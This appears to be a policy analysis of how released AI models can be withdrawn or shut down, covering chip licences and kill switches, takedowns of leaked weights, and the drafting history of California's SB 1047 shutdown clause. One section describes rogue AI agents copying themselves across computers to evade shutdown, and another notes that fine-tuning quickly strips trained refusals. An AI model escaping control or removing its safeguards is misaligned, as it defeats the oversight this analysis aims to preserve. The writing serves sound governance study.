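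NVIDIA rejected the broader idea in August, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in and create other weaknesses, and that no secret back door could be a good one. The company also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese customers might not buy a chip that the US government could turn off.

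CNAS had answered part of this objection the year before. It proposed licences that buyers would know about, like the product keys for commercial software, with no secret monitoring. That removes the secrecy, but a public control can still have security flaws. CNAS accepted that companies do not usually design today's commercial versions of such controls to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It recommended public prizes for finding flaws, and trials in low-risk settings before anyone relied on the controls against a hostile owner.

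An expiring licence is safer than a remote kill switch in one way, because it has no "off" command for a hacker to send. A hacker could still do a great deal of damage by disrupting the renewal service until licences expired. Longer licences would reduce that risk but, as with locked models, would also make a shutdown slower.

Ansari argues that controls need not be tamper-proof. Under a treaty, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as at nuclear sites. This could work well for large data centres, whose operators can't easily hide them and have a lot to lose. It is less suitable for an urgent stop order, because inspectors may discover the tampering only after the model has been running for months.

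Whoever issues the licences could abuse even a perfectly secure control. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, since many states will not accept that another country can switch off their computers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require approval from all, or a majority, of an agreed group of governments. If every government had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips by refusing, whereas under majority rule no single government in a group of three or more could do so. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

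Petrie and colleagues also recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that outsiders can look for back doors. Buyers would still have to trust that the chip they received matched the published design.

Supporters of security features on chips hope that reluctant buyers will accept them in return for access to more chips. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department exempt hardware with agreed security features from new export restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling chips to countries that might otherwise lose access because of smuggling.

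This may persuade a country that has no other source of advanced chips, but China is developing its own. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the controls push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, those buyers will be able to run any model whose weights are public on hardware that American licences don't affect.

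## Stopping copies that other people hold

When a released copy runs on ordinary chips without a key, stopping it depends on the people who hold or host it. A developer or a court can contact a website within an hour, but may never identify someone running the same model on a laptop. The table lists the parties who are easiest to reach first.

| Who holds or hosts the copy | What someone could order | How to find the copy | What would remain |
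|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that distribute weights | Remove the files and block new uploads | Names, uploaders' accounts and file matching | Everything that people have already downloaded |
| Companies that serve the model to customers | Stop serving it | Their public lists of models, or test questions | Copies that customers can run elsewhere |
| General cloud companies | Switch off the customer's machines | Customer records, complaints, investigations | Any copy the customer keeps outside that cloud |
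| Known organisations running it privately | Stop using it and delete it | Licence records, staff who report it, inspections | Copies that the organisation overlooks or hides |
| Unknown individuals | Obey a general ban | Usually only after they attract attention | Most of their copies |
| Autonomous software | Nothing, so orders go to the owners of the machines | Traces on networks and in computer systems | Copies on machines that nobody has found |

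### Sites that distribute the weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who asked for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later the weights leaked on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository and claimed that most or all of its forks, which are linked copies made by other users, infringed to the same extent. By the next day, GitHub had applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but Meta had not sent it until about two and a half weeks after the leak.

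A notice to GitHub could not affect copies that users had adapted to widely available hardware. One user ran the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on a single data-centre GPU, and Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro.

On 31 March someone challenged even the removal from GitHub, sending a counter-notice that argued LLaMA was not copyrightable, partly because Meta had trained it on publicly available data. According to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has started legal action. A developer that relies on copyright must therefore be ready to sue, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights at all. A law that banned distribution of a particular model would avoid this problem.

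In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, quotes their complaint that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024. Its researchers deleted a model called WizardLM-2 a few hours after releasing it because they had accidentally missed a required test of how readily it produced abusive text. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

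Withdrawing a model within a few hours can be too late because only one downloader has to share the files. Suppose 1,000 people download a model before its developer withdraws it, and each has a 1% chance of uploading it again, independently of the others. The chance that nobody uploads it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of preventing any re-upload, the developer would have to withdraw the model after about 69 downloads.

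Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, stayed online much longer. In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that the data used to train models of this kind contained images of child abuse. He later called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce such images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, about eight months after the report. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

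Runway deleted its page for the model, but this did not clear the model from Hugging Face. On the site's forum, aki0327 reported that the page was gone, and another user replied that a different repository had the same content. Deleting a page leaves other people's copies in place, so to clear a model from the site, Hugging Face itself would have to search for those copies and keep checking new uploads.

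Some uploaders make that search harder by giving copies generic names. In 2025, people re-uploaded thousands of models that Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, had deleted. These models produced likenesses of real people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that the new copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for the people's names would not find the copies.

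### Recognising a renamed or altered copy

A platform can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, even if the file has been renamed. People looking for the deleted Civitai models could find the new copies by entering the original hashes. If Civitai had shared its list of hashes, Hugging Face could have used it to block the same files. Two cooperating sites could therefore stop a lot of simple re-uploading with little effort.

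A hash can't identify a model once someone fine-tunes or compresses it, because changing even one number in the file changes the hash. The fingerprints in OML 1.0 are more durable, and at least half survived fine-tuning in its designers' tests. If half survive, an investigator who asks ten of the secret questions at random has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5^10) of picking none that survived.

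This check works only on public services, and only if the developer put the fingerprints in before release.

A platform could also compare models for signs of common ancestry, but on a large site this would produce many false matches. Suppose a site hosts two million models, including 500 derivatives of one it wants to remove. A test that recognises 95% of true derivatives and wrongly flags one in a thousand other models would find 475 derivatives, but it would also flag about 2,000 unrelated models. Roughly four out of five matches would be wrong. Staff would need to check the matches before removing anything, or the site would delete the work of many people who had never used the banned model.

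### Companies that serve the model to customers

Many people use open-weight models by sending requests to a company that runs them, much as they would with a closed model, rather than by downloading the weights. The companies usually advertise which models they offer, so an investigator can find most of these companies with a web search. They also have business addresses and customers, which gives them reasons to obey a legal order.

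People who hold copies of a model may keep running them after the developer withdraws it. OctoAI was one of the companies that began serving WizardLM-2 soon after its release. When Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI kept offering it and commissioned its own safety test. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the model passed 98.33% of 9,900 test prompts. Mixtral-8x22B, the Mistral AI model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make WizardLM-2, passed 89.46%.

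OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and the test covered only abusive text. But if the result is right, stopping WizardLM-2 would have sent some customers back to a model that produced more abusive text. A host may therefore have a reasonable argument for continuing. A law that requires hosts to stop would need to specify who can hear such an argument and whether the model stays available in the meantime.

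OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep replacing the model with the best available fine-tuned version. OctoAI did not hide the model's identity, but an inspector checking a list of product names could easily have missed it.

Other companies kept the withdrawn models available for a year or more. In April 2026, DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* page still offered the smaller version of Microsoft's model, with files dated 16 April 2024. DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page was still up in September 2025, a year after Runway removed the model.

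An authority could have contacted DeepInfra at any time during those years, so the listings are weak evidence that nobody could have stopped the services. They mainly show that withdrawal by the developer doesn't by itself stop the services.

A company that serves the model can also use the milder restrictions that a developer can apply on its own servers. If the model has many legitimate users, these restrictions may reduce harm without pushing everyone to private copies that nobody monitors.

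### General cloud companies

A customer can instead rent a bare machine from a cloud company and install the model on it. The cloud company could switch the machine off within minutes, but unlike a specialised host, it may not know which machine is running the model.

An order to a cloud company is therefore much more useful if it names a customer rather than a model. The company needs only its billing records to find all the machines a customer rents, but to find every copy of Ergo it would have to inspect what its customers are doing. Most customers pay on the understanding that it won't.

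Secure enclaves make it harder for a cloud company to find these copies, because they hide what a machine is running from the machine's owner, which in a cloud is the cloud company. The technology that would let a developer keep control of locked weights could thus prevent a cloud company from finding an unlocked model. A government could require customers to provide attestations of the software they run, but this would mean monitoring many lawful users to find a few unlawful ones.

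A more modest measure is for cloud companies to check who their customers are. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, recommend strong identity checks, mainly to stop rogue AI systems from renting computers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The same checks could help a cloud company recognise a person it had cut off who tried to open another account. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed both identity checks and a shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters.

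After a cut-off, the customer may still have the weights on a drive and can take them to another company or country. Finding another machine that can run a model as large as Ergo is difficult. If several large cloud companies acted on the same order, they could make a big model expensive and inconvenient to run, but they would have much less effect on a model that fits on a laptop.

### Organisations that run the model privately

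A bank or hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is harder to find than a company that sells access to the model. An authority may be able to identify the bank or hospital if it accepted a licence under its own name or mentioned the model in public. Otherwise, the authority may have to rely on inspections or on staff who report the model's use. Once the authority finds the organisation, a legal order should usually work, because its managers could face penalties.

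Developers can sometimes get copies removed without going to court. In an apparent recent case, the Heretic Free Software Project removed its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images connected with its face recognition system and any algorithms developed from those images. Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete theirs.

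The Rite Aid order extended to third parties, but only through a company that knew who they were. Neither Everalbum nor Rite Aid had published weights for anonymous people to download. If the FTC gave a similar order to the developer of an open-weight model, the developer could delete its own files and write to its known customers, but it could do little more than publish a notice for everyone else.

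Verifying that an organisation has complied is also difficult. An inspector can examine a particular disk but cannot prove that no employee has a backup. This limitation matters most when the organisation wants to keep using the model.

### Unknown individuals

A government could forbid everyone in the country from running a model. People who had downloaded it could obey without anyone having to identify them, and many probably would. The government could punish the others only if it found them.

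Finding someone who has a copy usually depends on evidence other than the model itself. Police might discover a copy while investigating a fraud, or a website might trace abusive images to an account. Someone who uses the model quietly at home leaves no such evidence. The authorities would also find many people only after the harm that the ban was supposed to prevent.

Looking for private copies in advance would require much more intrusive powers. Barnett and colleagues list limits on sales of consumer computers, and perhaps mandatory monitoring of some hardware, as possible measures. They rate the technology for this as low in readiness, meaning that it has no working prototypes and important parts of it are still undefined. Searching people's computers would also expose their private documents, and would miss copies stored on disconnected drives.

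### Copies run by autonomous software

An AI agent can be much easier to stop than its behaviour suggests. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on models that OpenAI could switch off. An agent is harder to stop if it can copy its model's weights to new machines and run them there, and with an open-weight model it would not have to steal the weights first.

Such an agent has no address to which a court can send an order. But the machines it uses have owners, most of whom would presumably want to remove it. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing it through network addresses and using tools that recognise AI-written text. In their optimistic scenario, it has spread to a few data centres, which the authorities can easily locate and switch off. In their pessimistic scenario, many copies are running on home computers or on a network of hijacked machines, and finding them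 all could be "effectively impossible".

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI threatened human survival or the continuity of the government. In this scenario, the AI copies itself over the internet to computers around the world and coordinates the copies. Vermeer cites a 2024 analysis of this threat by the research institute METR.

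The paper examines three drastic responses: damaging electronics over large areas with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computers or remove it from them.

Vermeer draws three conclusions:

1. Existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable or effective solution once a rogue AI has spread around the world.
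2. Governments and companies need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because unilateral action at short notice is risky and probably insufficient.
3. Since good countermeasures are lacking, it is especially important to prevent the situation from arising.

Each option could also do great harm. Other nuclear powers might mistake the pulses for the start of a war, and the explosions would damage the power supplies and communications needed to respond. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services, and it could contain the AI but not remove it. Vermeer considers the AI tools more promising, but they are highly speculative and people might lose control of them too.

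These conclusions apply to an extreme case. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer expects such measures to be better than a nuclear pulse when authorities can identify specific targets. So the paper is good evidence against counting on a last-minute global shutdown, but it doesn't show that authorities would be unable to stop a few copies in known places.

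*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise that also pointed to the need for preparation. In four sessions, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. Participants also wanted very different responses depending on whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI acting alone, so they needed to know quickly who was responsible.

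### What a global halt would require

METR's scenario concerns copies that have already escaped, while MIRI's researchers mostly ask what governments would have to build to stop dangerous AI before that happens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide, and "Halt" for an enforced moratorium, possibly lasting decades, on developing and deploying the most advanced AI.

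A project is much easier to stop than a copy because it has staff, buildings and large numbers of chips, while a copy of a finished model may be a folder on somebody's computer. A government could therefore have a working Off Switch in this sense and still be unable to stop a released model.

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three activities that authorities might need to restrict: training, further training of existing models, and inference. They write that if a dangerous model already exists, authorities would need to focus on inference. A worldwide ban on making new AI chips, one of the plans they consider, would slow the development of future models but would not stop a released model from running on existing chips.

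They list 35 measures that might contribute to a halt and rate how ready the technology for each one is. They rate 15 as high (no technological obstacles), 12 as medium and 8 as low. The 15 include data-centre inspections and limits on releasing open-weight models. The ratings cover only technology, so a measure can be rated high even if governments would find it very hard to agree on.

The ratings suggest that halting a few large data centres is mostly a political problem, while halting copies on consumer computers is also a technical one. Barnett and colleagues hope that a halt could exclude consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI comes to need very little computing power. An open release could therefore mean that inspectors have to monitor computers in people's homes as well as data centres. Barnett and colleagues see this as a reason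 to limit such releases early, and warn that regulating dangerous AI after deployment "may not be possible at all".

Someone who doubts that a released model could become dangerous enough to justify a halt will see the intrusive monitoring as a drawback of the halt itself. They will also think that restricting releases now gives up real benefits to prepare for an emergency that may never come. Both sides can accept that a halt would be harder after a release, but they disagree about how likely it is that anyone will need one.

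An international halt would also need the cooperation of every country with a large number of chips. If one such country refused to join, people elsewhere could send their computing work there, and a model banned everywhere else could keep running. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), mainly aims, as its title indicates, to prevent the creation of future systems, not to recall today's models.

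### Removing easy access or every copy

An order to remove a model from websites and commercial services can prevent a lot of harm even if copies remain, because it makes the model harder to find and use.

In *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a forum thread about another withdrawn image generator, someone who misses the model asks whether anyone can bring it back and receives a link to other copies. A second person asks whether these have to be installed on a computer or whether there is an online version, and the person who posted the link doesn't know. The copies were available to anyone who knew how to install them, but the first user hadn't found them alone and the second was unsure how to use them. These people wanted to make art, so the thread also shows that removal inconveniences harmless users.

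Kapoor and colleagues point out that even when weights are public, people may lack the expertise or computing power to use them. Serving companies remove both obstacles, since a customer needs only an account and a payment card. An order that stops these companies from serving the model brings back both obstacles, which are substantial for a model the size of Ergo.

Whether it is worth ordering people to stop using their copies depends on who would cause the harm. Suppose 10,000 casual users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident with a model, and ten determined users each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of incidents is 1 from the casual users and 0.1 from the determined ones. An order that stops 90% of the casual users and none of the determined ones would reduce the total from 1.1 to 0.2, or by about 82%.

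If the determined users are much more capable and each has a 1 in 2 chance of causing an incident, they account for five expected incidents. The same order then reduces the expected total only from 6 to 5.1, or by 15%.

The first set of numbers seems to better fit harassment and simple fraud, where many people do limited damage and some will give up if the tool is inconvenient. The second is closer to a biological attack, where a small group with one working copy could cause a disaster.

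Delay is valuable too, especially in cybersecurity. If a model can exploit a flaw that already has a fix, each week of delay gives more people time to install the fix. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive the fix each week. An order that delays attackers by three weeks would leave them an eighth as many targets, even if every attacker eventually obtained the model. The same delay would help less against a danger with no fix on the way.

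The strongest argument for removing easy access holds even if some copies are never found, but it requires that many of the likely misusers be casual or that defenders make good use of the extra time. A law that counts a shutdown as successful only when every copy has stopped would ignore these benefits and require something that nobody has managed to do with a popular model after its release.

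## What California's SB 1047 required and what its critics understood

California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics, including many people in the AI industry, took this to mean that every downloaded copy would need a kill switch. Supporters replied that the requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled. Each side could find some support in the text, because lawmakers amended the bill ten times between March and August and changed the definition of "full shutdown" at least three times.

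### Which models needed an off switch

The bill applied to "covered models", which by the summer of 2024 meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on 18 June, put the operations threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that then existed. The bill therefore would not have required anyone to add an off switch to a model already on the market.

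Lawmakers wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage.

A developer had to have the shutdown capability in place before it began training. It also had to write a safety protocol describing when it would use the capability. Outside a court case, the developer would decide whether to shut a model down. The final text added that the developer should consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a danger O'Brien and colleagues had also raised in their work on deployment corrections.

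Early versions of the bill exempted a developer that could show in advance that its model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The Assembly committee removed this exemption in June. Its amendments therefore required a shutdown capability for more models, but also reduced the number of copies that a shutdown had to reach.

### The first definition: copies held by "a person"

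Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). It defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and every copy and derivative of it, on any machine or storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The 8 April version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), kept this wording.

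The difficulty is in the words "a person". Suppose Ergo had been large enough to count as a covered model. If "a person" meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown, Amazon would have needed to be able to stop Ergo on its own machines and any it rented. If it meant any person at all, Amazon would also have needed to be able to stop the software company's fine-tuned version and the copy in the private office.

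The definition also included computers "remotely provided by agreement". This sounds like a developer renting machines from a cloud company, which fits the narrow reading better. But the bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation, and the shutdown clause did not limit the word to developers. On the broad reading, the requirement would have covered every copy except those held by governments.

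A careful lawyer could not have advised a developer to rely on the narrow reading, because the penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million on that basis, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

### The June exception for standard licences

Supporters of open-source AI worried that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The California Legislature responded with two changes in the 5 June version of the bill.

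The first replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster", meaning the original developer and the owners of very large data centres. The software company and the private office would no longer have counted unless they ran their copies in such a data centre.

The second was an exception for models that people had received under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. Apache 2.0 is such a licence because it offers everyone the same terms and the developer doesn't choose who may accept them. A developer that released weights under Apache 2.0 would not have had to be able to shut down the copies people downloaded.

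Some copies would still have been a problem. Meta's case-by-case licences for its first LLaMA model, for example, look discretionary. The exception also did not address people who had received the weights without a licence, such as those who downloaded LLaMA after the leak. If a covered model had leaked in the same way and someone had run it in a large data centre, the bill, read literally, would have required the developer to be able to stop it there, which the developer could do only with the data centre's help.

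### The committee's rewrite

The Assembly committee replaced the whole definition less than two weeks later. Under its text of 18 June, a full shutdown meant stopping "any of the following":

1. Training runs for covered models.
2. "A covered model", with no further condition.
3. Derivatives of covered models, if they were "controlled by a developer".

The words "controlled by a developer" appear only in the third item. Someone reading the list alone could conclude that a developer had to be able to stop the covered model everywhere it ran, but derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

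Another definition in the same text supports the opposite reading. It classed "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, so an unchanged copy of Ergo that someone had downloaded would have come under the third item. Amazon would have had to stop that copy only if Amazon controlled it. The second item would then have covered only the original that the developer kept.

This is the better reading, but the bill's wording left some doubt. An exact copy of a covered model is also, in the ordinary sense, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it arguably met both definitions. A developer would have had to compare several clauses, and probably read the committee's analysis, to be confident that it had no duty over downloaded copies.

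The committee classed exact copies as derivatives to close a loophole. The 5 June version exempted derivatives from most of the bill's duties, whoever owned them, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and argued that the duties did not apply to the copy. The committee therefore made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

The phrase "any of the following" was also a mistake, or at least careless. Read literally, it meant that a developer able to halt only a model's training could already carry out a "full shutdown".

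### The text that passed

Lawmakers fixed both problems before the final votes at the end of August. In the text the California Legislature sent to the governor, a full shutdown meant stopping "all of the following", and the second item had become "a covered model controlled by a developer". Under this version, Amazon would have needed to be able to stop Ergo on Bedrock and on its own internal machines, but not the software company's version or the copy in the private office.

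The table shows how the definition changed, together with the separate duty on data centres and the orders a court could make.

| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | What operators of computing clusters had to be able to do | What courts could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 8 April | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Carry out a full shutdown in an emergency | Full shutdown, and deletion of the model and its weights |
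| 5 June | All copies and derivatives held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences | The same | The same, with some limits before 2026 |
| 18 June, committee text | "A covered model", and derivatives controlled by a developer | Shut down the machines a customer was using to train or operate its models | Full shutdown and deletion |
| Passed in late August | The model and its derivatives, where a developer controlled them | Shut down the machines used for models under the customer's control | Injunctions and any other appropriate relief, with no mention of shutdown or deletion |

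The final text still did not define "controlled". The term clearly covered a model on the developer's own servers, and presumably one on a partner's servers if a contract let the developer withdraw it. A copy held under a revocable licence is harder to classify. Someone might have argued that Meta controlled any copy of Llama whose licence it could end.

The same uncertainty would have affected technical locks. A developer could stop downloaded copies of a model that needed the developer's key to run, so it might well have "controlled" those copies and had to keep the ability to stop them. Publishing weights without a lock would have created no such duty, so the clause could have given developers a small reason to avoid keeping any control over what they released.

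The definition of a derivative also had an apparent drafting error. It included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that clause didn't cover a copy fine-tuned for $1,000. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, since *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's sponsors, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. A court would probably have followed the evident purpose. The error matters little for downloaded copies, which the developer didn't control anyway, but it could have caused a dispute over cheaply fine-tuned copies that a developer kept.

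### The duty on computing clusters

From the start, the bill also applied to companies that provide the computing power to train large models, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) noted for a hearing on 2 April. These companies had to check who their large customers were and be able to shut them down.

The February text required an operator to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" in an emergency. It defined that term in relation to copies of a particular model, which was awkward because a cloud company may not know which models its customers are running. The June rewrite solved this by applying the duty to machines, which an operator can shut down without knowing what models are on them. As CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records, the version of 20 June required the operator to be able to shut down "any resources" that the customer was using to train or operate its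 models.

This clause was the only part of the final bill that could have reached a released model in someone else's hands. It referred to "models under the customer's control", whether or not the customer had trained them or they were covered models. If a very large customer ran a downloaded model in a cloud data centre, the cloud company would have needed to be able to switch those machines off. Of the five meanings of shutdown, this fits a limited duty to halt copies held by others.

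SB 1047's rule on computing clusters would have affected few customers because it covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H200 chip performs roughly 10^15 per second at a precision common in training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to qualify, or about 25,000 if one counted the chip's fastest low-precision mode.

The duty also applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Eight H200s can run a compressed version of Ergo, but they would take about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations:

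10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 400 years

Anyone running a downloaded model on eight rented chips, a laptop or a private server would therefore have been far below the threshold on any sensible reading.

Operators also faced much smaller penalties than developers. In the final text, the maximum was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

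### What a court could order

The early versions let courts order "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model", or a full shutdown. Courts could order deletion only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The 5 June version also barred courts from ordering deletion for violations before 2026, and limited shutdown orders for those violations to models that posed an imminent threat.

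These powers would have let a court order deletion "against the person responsible for a violation". If Amazon had broken the law, a court could have told it to delete Ergo from its own machines, but the software company would have kept its copy unless it had broken the law too. The powers may still have encouraged the idea that the state could erase a model people had downloaded.

The final text mentioned neither shutdown nor deletion. It allowed injunctions, damages and any other relief a court considered appropriate, so a judge could still have ordered a developer to stop running a model or delete it. The sponsors' summary describes an injunction as an order to "modify or cease" behaviour. Removing the explicit powers probably softened the bill's wording more than it limited what a court could do.

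### What the drafters said they meant

The Assembly committee and the bill's sponsors wrote that the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. The committee acknowledged that the requirement had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". It said its amendments would exclude derivatives that the developer didn't control, and would allow the shutdown capability to be in the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than in the model itself. The committee seems to have meant that a developer could comply by switching off its machines. The bill did not require special chips that check for a licence.

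In its opening summary, the committee wrote that people who download models could "rest easy" because those models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. In their summary, they wrote that once a developer has released a model's weights, copies used by other people "are not controlled by the developer", so the shutdown requirement does not apply to those copies. They added that the bill did not prescribe how a developer should carry out a shutdown.

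This was the meaning called developer-hosted halting in the earlier list of five. The summary describes the bill as it stood in August, so it can't prove what the drafters intended in February. The committee's analysis is better evidence of what the June text was meant to do, because the committee wrote the amendments it was explaining. The analysis also confirms that the earlier wording had caused confusion, since there would otherwise have been little need to clarify it.

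### The objection to a kill switch in every copy

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made the kill-switch objection on behalf of a group of trade associations. The Assembly committee quoted its letter, which was about the 5 June version of the bill. CalChamber wrote that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models", making the models harder to release openly. It called the new exceptions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient".

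CalChamber assumed that shutdown meant remote revocation. No version of the bill used the words "into their models", but the assumption followed from the broad reading of the February text. A developer that must be able to stop copies on strangers' machines needs a shutdown mechanism that is distributed with the model. Nobody knows how to build a switch into plain weights that a determined holder cannot remove, so under that reading the requirement would in practice have prohibited open release.

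By 5 June the text no longer supported this conclusion for most downloaded copies. CalChamber was still right that the exception was hard to interpret, because it defined what a shutdown did "not mean" and depended on a licence being "not" discretionary and "not" negotiated. It was also unclear how the exception applied to leaked copies and individually approved licences. The committee replaced the wording, so it evidently agreed that it was poor.

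Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, later made the best-known version of the objection, in *Fortune* on 6 August. She wrote that the bill required models above a certain size to include a "kill switch", and argued that developers would be reluctant to build on programs that somebody might delete. This again assumed that someone could revoke a downloaded model remotely. The concern behind it is reasonable, because a company that spends a year building a product on a downloaded model needs to know that the model will keep working.

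When Li wrote, the version in print was the one from 3 July, according to the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). By then the committee had rewritten the definition. The June and final texts both limited the duty over derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" and counted an exact copy as a derivative. Li's description would have been a fair reading of the February bill, but by August it was probably wrong, though the missing words in the June text leave some room for doubt.

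A more charitable explanation for why this objection persisted is that the bill was hard to follow. It changed every few weeks, its most alarming version came first, and the crucial limit depended on a definition elsewhere in the text. Someone who read the bill carefully in the spring could easily have had an outdated understanding of it by summer.

### The objection that releasing weights would be too risky

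Even without a duty to shut down downloaded copies, a developer could have decided that releasing the weights was too legally risky. This objection concerned other parts of the bill, and the text supported it much better than it supported the objection about shutdown.

The February version required a developer to put reasonable safeguards in place before public release to prevent anyone from using the model "or a derivative model" to cause a critical harm. The developer also had to prevent people from using the model to create a harmful derivative, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The test of whether a model was hazardous included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified it.

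Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, argued within days of the bill's introduction that it would effectively outlaw new open-source models. This overstated the bill's effect on models that remained harmless even after modification. But the developer of a more capable model would have needed safeguards that survived retraining by strangers, and the usual safeguards do not. In Proud and Fram's experiments, eight training steps undid most of a model's trained refusals.

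The Assembly committee itself provided some of the best evidence for this objection. Under its amendments, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new model and took over responsibility for it. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The committee noted that the threshold was nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

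A developer could be responsible for an enormous range of modifications that it had no part in. The committee illustrated this problem with GPT-4. According to leaked figures that the committee thought were roughly right, OpenAI had trained that model on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The original training therefore used about 65 million times as much text as it took to start changing the model.

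Meta made a similar argument in a letter to Wiener in late June, shortly after the committee's rewrite. It said developers could not release models openly without accepting an untenable level of liability. This argument did not depend on any of the five meanings of shutdown, and neither did one from Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Ng wrote in June that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications and leave the general technology alone. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If the motor's maker were liable for the bomb, it might stop making useful motors.

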